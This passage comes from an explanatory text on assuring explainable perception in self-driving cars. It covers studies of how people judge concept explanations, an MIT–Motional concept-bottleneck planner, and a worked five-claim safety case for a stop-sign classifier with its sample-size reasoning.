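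The second row suggests that the system has learned the general idea of a person on the tracks, while the third suggests that it consistently mistakes walking for standing. Participants rated the two about equally, although they noticed when the snippets got the position relative to the tracks wrong. Their ratings are partly defensible, because what a person is doing on the tracks may affect the danger.

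Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, therefore varied the background, which is clearly irrelevant. They warned their 59 participants that very similar pictures could mean that the system wouldn't recognise other scenes. Even so, the average rating was 55.0 when all the explanatory pictures had the same background and 53.6 when the background varied, which was not a significant difference. Only five participants clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred repeated ones. When the person's distance from the tracks varied between pictures, participants rated the system higher if the background stayed the same, even though a shortcut would produce that pattern.

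Both studies used novices and hand-made explanations, so experienced assurers might do better with real ones. Still, if the top pictures for *octagonal* all show stop signs on suburban streets, a reviewer could mistake their similarity for precision. The coherence scores for dictionary units have the same bias. An assurer should also ask for the scores on octagons in other settings.

### Concept explanations in a real car

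Concept explanations can also correct a wrong impression. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, published in *Nature* in September 2026 by researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the car company Motional and elsewhere, introduces CW-Net. This method adds a layer of concepts such as "close to cyclist" to a planner, the network that chooses the car's path. The planner's final stage can base its decisions only on these concepts, according to Infobae's *El MIT creó un sistema para descifrar el razonamiento* (2026). In *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, written for MIT's news office, Zewe (2026) reports that the explanations helped safety drivers predict the car's behaviour in tests on a private track, and that a larger simulation study with non-experts gave similar results.

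In one test, the car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist. Infobae reports that the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and that the emergency brake stopped the car at the last moment. The concept for a bicycle had stayed almost inactive, according to Centrum.cz's *Autonomní auto podivně zabrzdilo u kuželu*, although the safety driver assumed that the car had recognised the cyclist. The car would have passed a test that recorded only whether it stopped.

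Centrum.cz also describes a car that stopped near a traffic cone, which seemed to be the reason. The active concept was a stopped vehicle, although there was no stopped vehicle there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place again, which ruled out the cone as the cause.

Eoin Kenny, the study's lead author, calls the planner's explanations "causally faithful", which is plausible because the planner has to use the concept scores. But a score can affect the decision without meaning what its name suggests. The "stopped vehicle" score helped the researchers find the fault because they compared it with the actual scene. The planner also uses lidar, which measures distances with laser light, so the results don't transfer directly to a classifier that receives only pictures.

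### Five claims about the stop sign

Suppose a sign classifier has a bottleneck with the scores *red*, *octagonal* and *number*, and its ODD covers daylight and dusk, clear air and light fog, and distances up to 60 metres. The top-level goal is that the car recognises at least 99% of stop signs in every combination of these conditions and responds safely when conditions are outside the ODD. An engineer could divide this goal into five claims.

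| Claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The concepts and conditions describe the task correctly. | A review against the sign regulations and the ODD | Two classes have identical concept lists, or the list omits a condition that occurs in the ODD. |
| Each score follows the concept it is named after. | Labelled photographs for every combination of factors, plus pairs in which only the shape, colour or lettering changes | Erasing the word STOP lowers the *octagonal* score below 0.8 although the outline is intact. |
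| The head answers "stop sign" whenever *red* and *octagonal* are at least 0.8 and *number* is below 0.45. | The proof about the head | The deployed head differs from the one in the proof, or receives an input that the proof left out. |
| The whole classifier recognises at least 99% of stop signs in each combination of conditions. | New photographs for each combination | The miss rate exceeds 1% in one combination, such as distant signs in fog at dusk. |
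| The car detects when conditions leave the ODD and responds in time. | Recorded drives into darkness and thicker fog | The monitor raises no alarm, or raises it too late for the car to respond. |

The claim about the whole classifier needs many photographs, because two levels each of light, fog and distance make eight combinations. As with the round signs in glare, 300 independent samples without a miss are enough for 95% confidence about one combination. For the same confidence about all eight at once, the engineer needs about 505 such samples in each, or roughly 4,000 in total. Fifty pictures of the same sign from one drive don't count as fifty independent samples.

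The proof supports the top-level goal only if the claim about the scores also holds. If erasing the lettering lowers the *octagonal* score, the engineer can no longer use the proof as evidence about octagonal signs, although the classifier may still pass the test on photographs.

For the photographs in that test, the proof adds nothing to the measured accuracy, since the engineer can check each answer directly. The proof is more useful when something changes or goes wrong. If the engineer retrains the feature extractor but keeps the head, the proof remains valid, but the engineer must retest the scores, the whole classifier and any monitor that uses the scores. If the classifier misses a stop sign with an *octagonal* score of 0.6, the engineer should first examine how the feature extractor handles that picture. If all three scores are within the proven limits and the classifier still misses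 the sign, there must be a mistake in the proof or in the software that runs the head.
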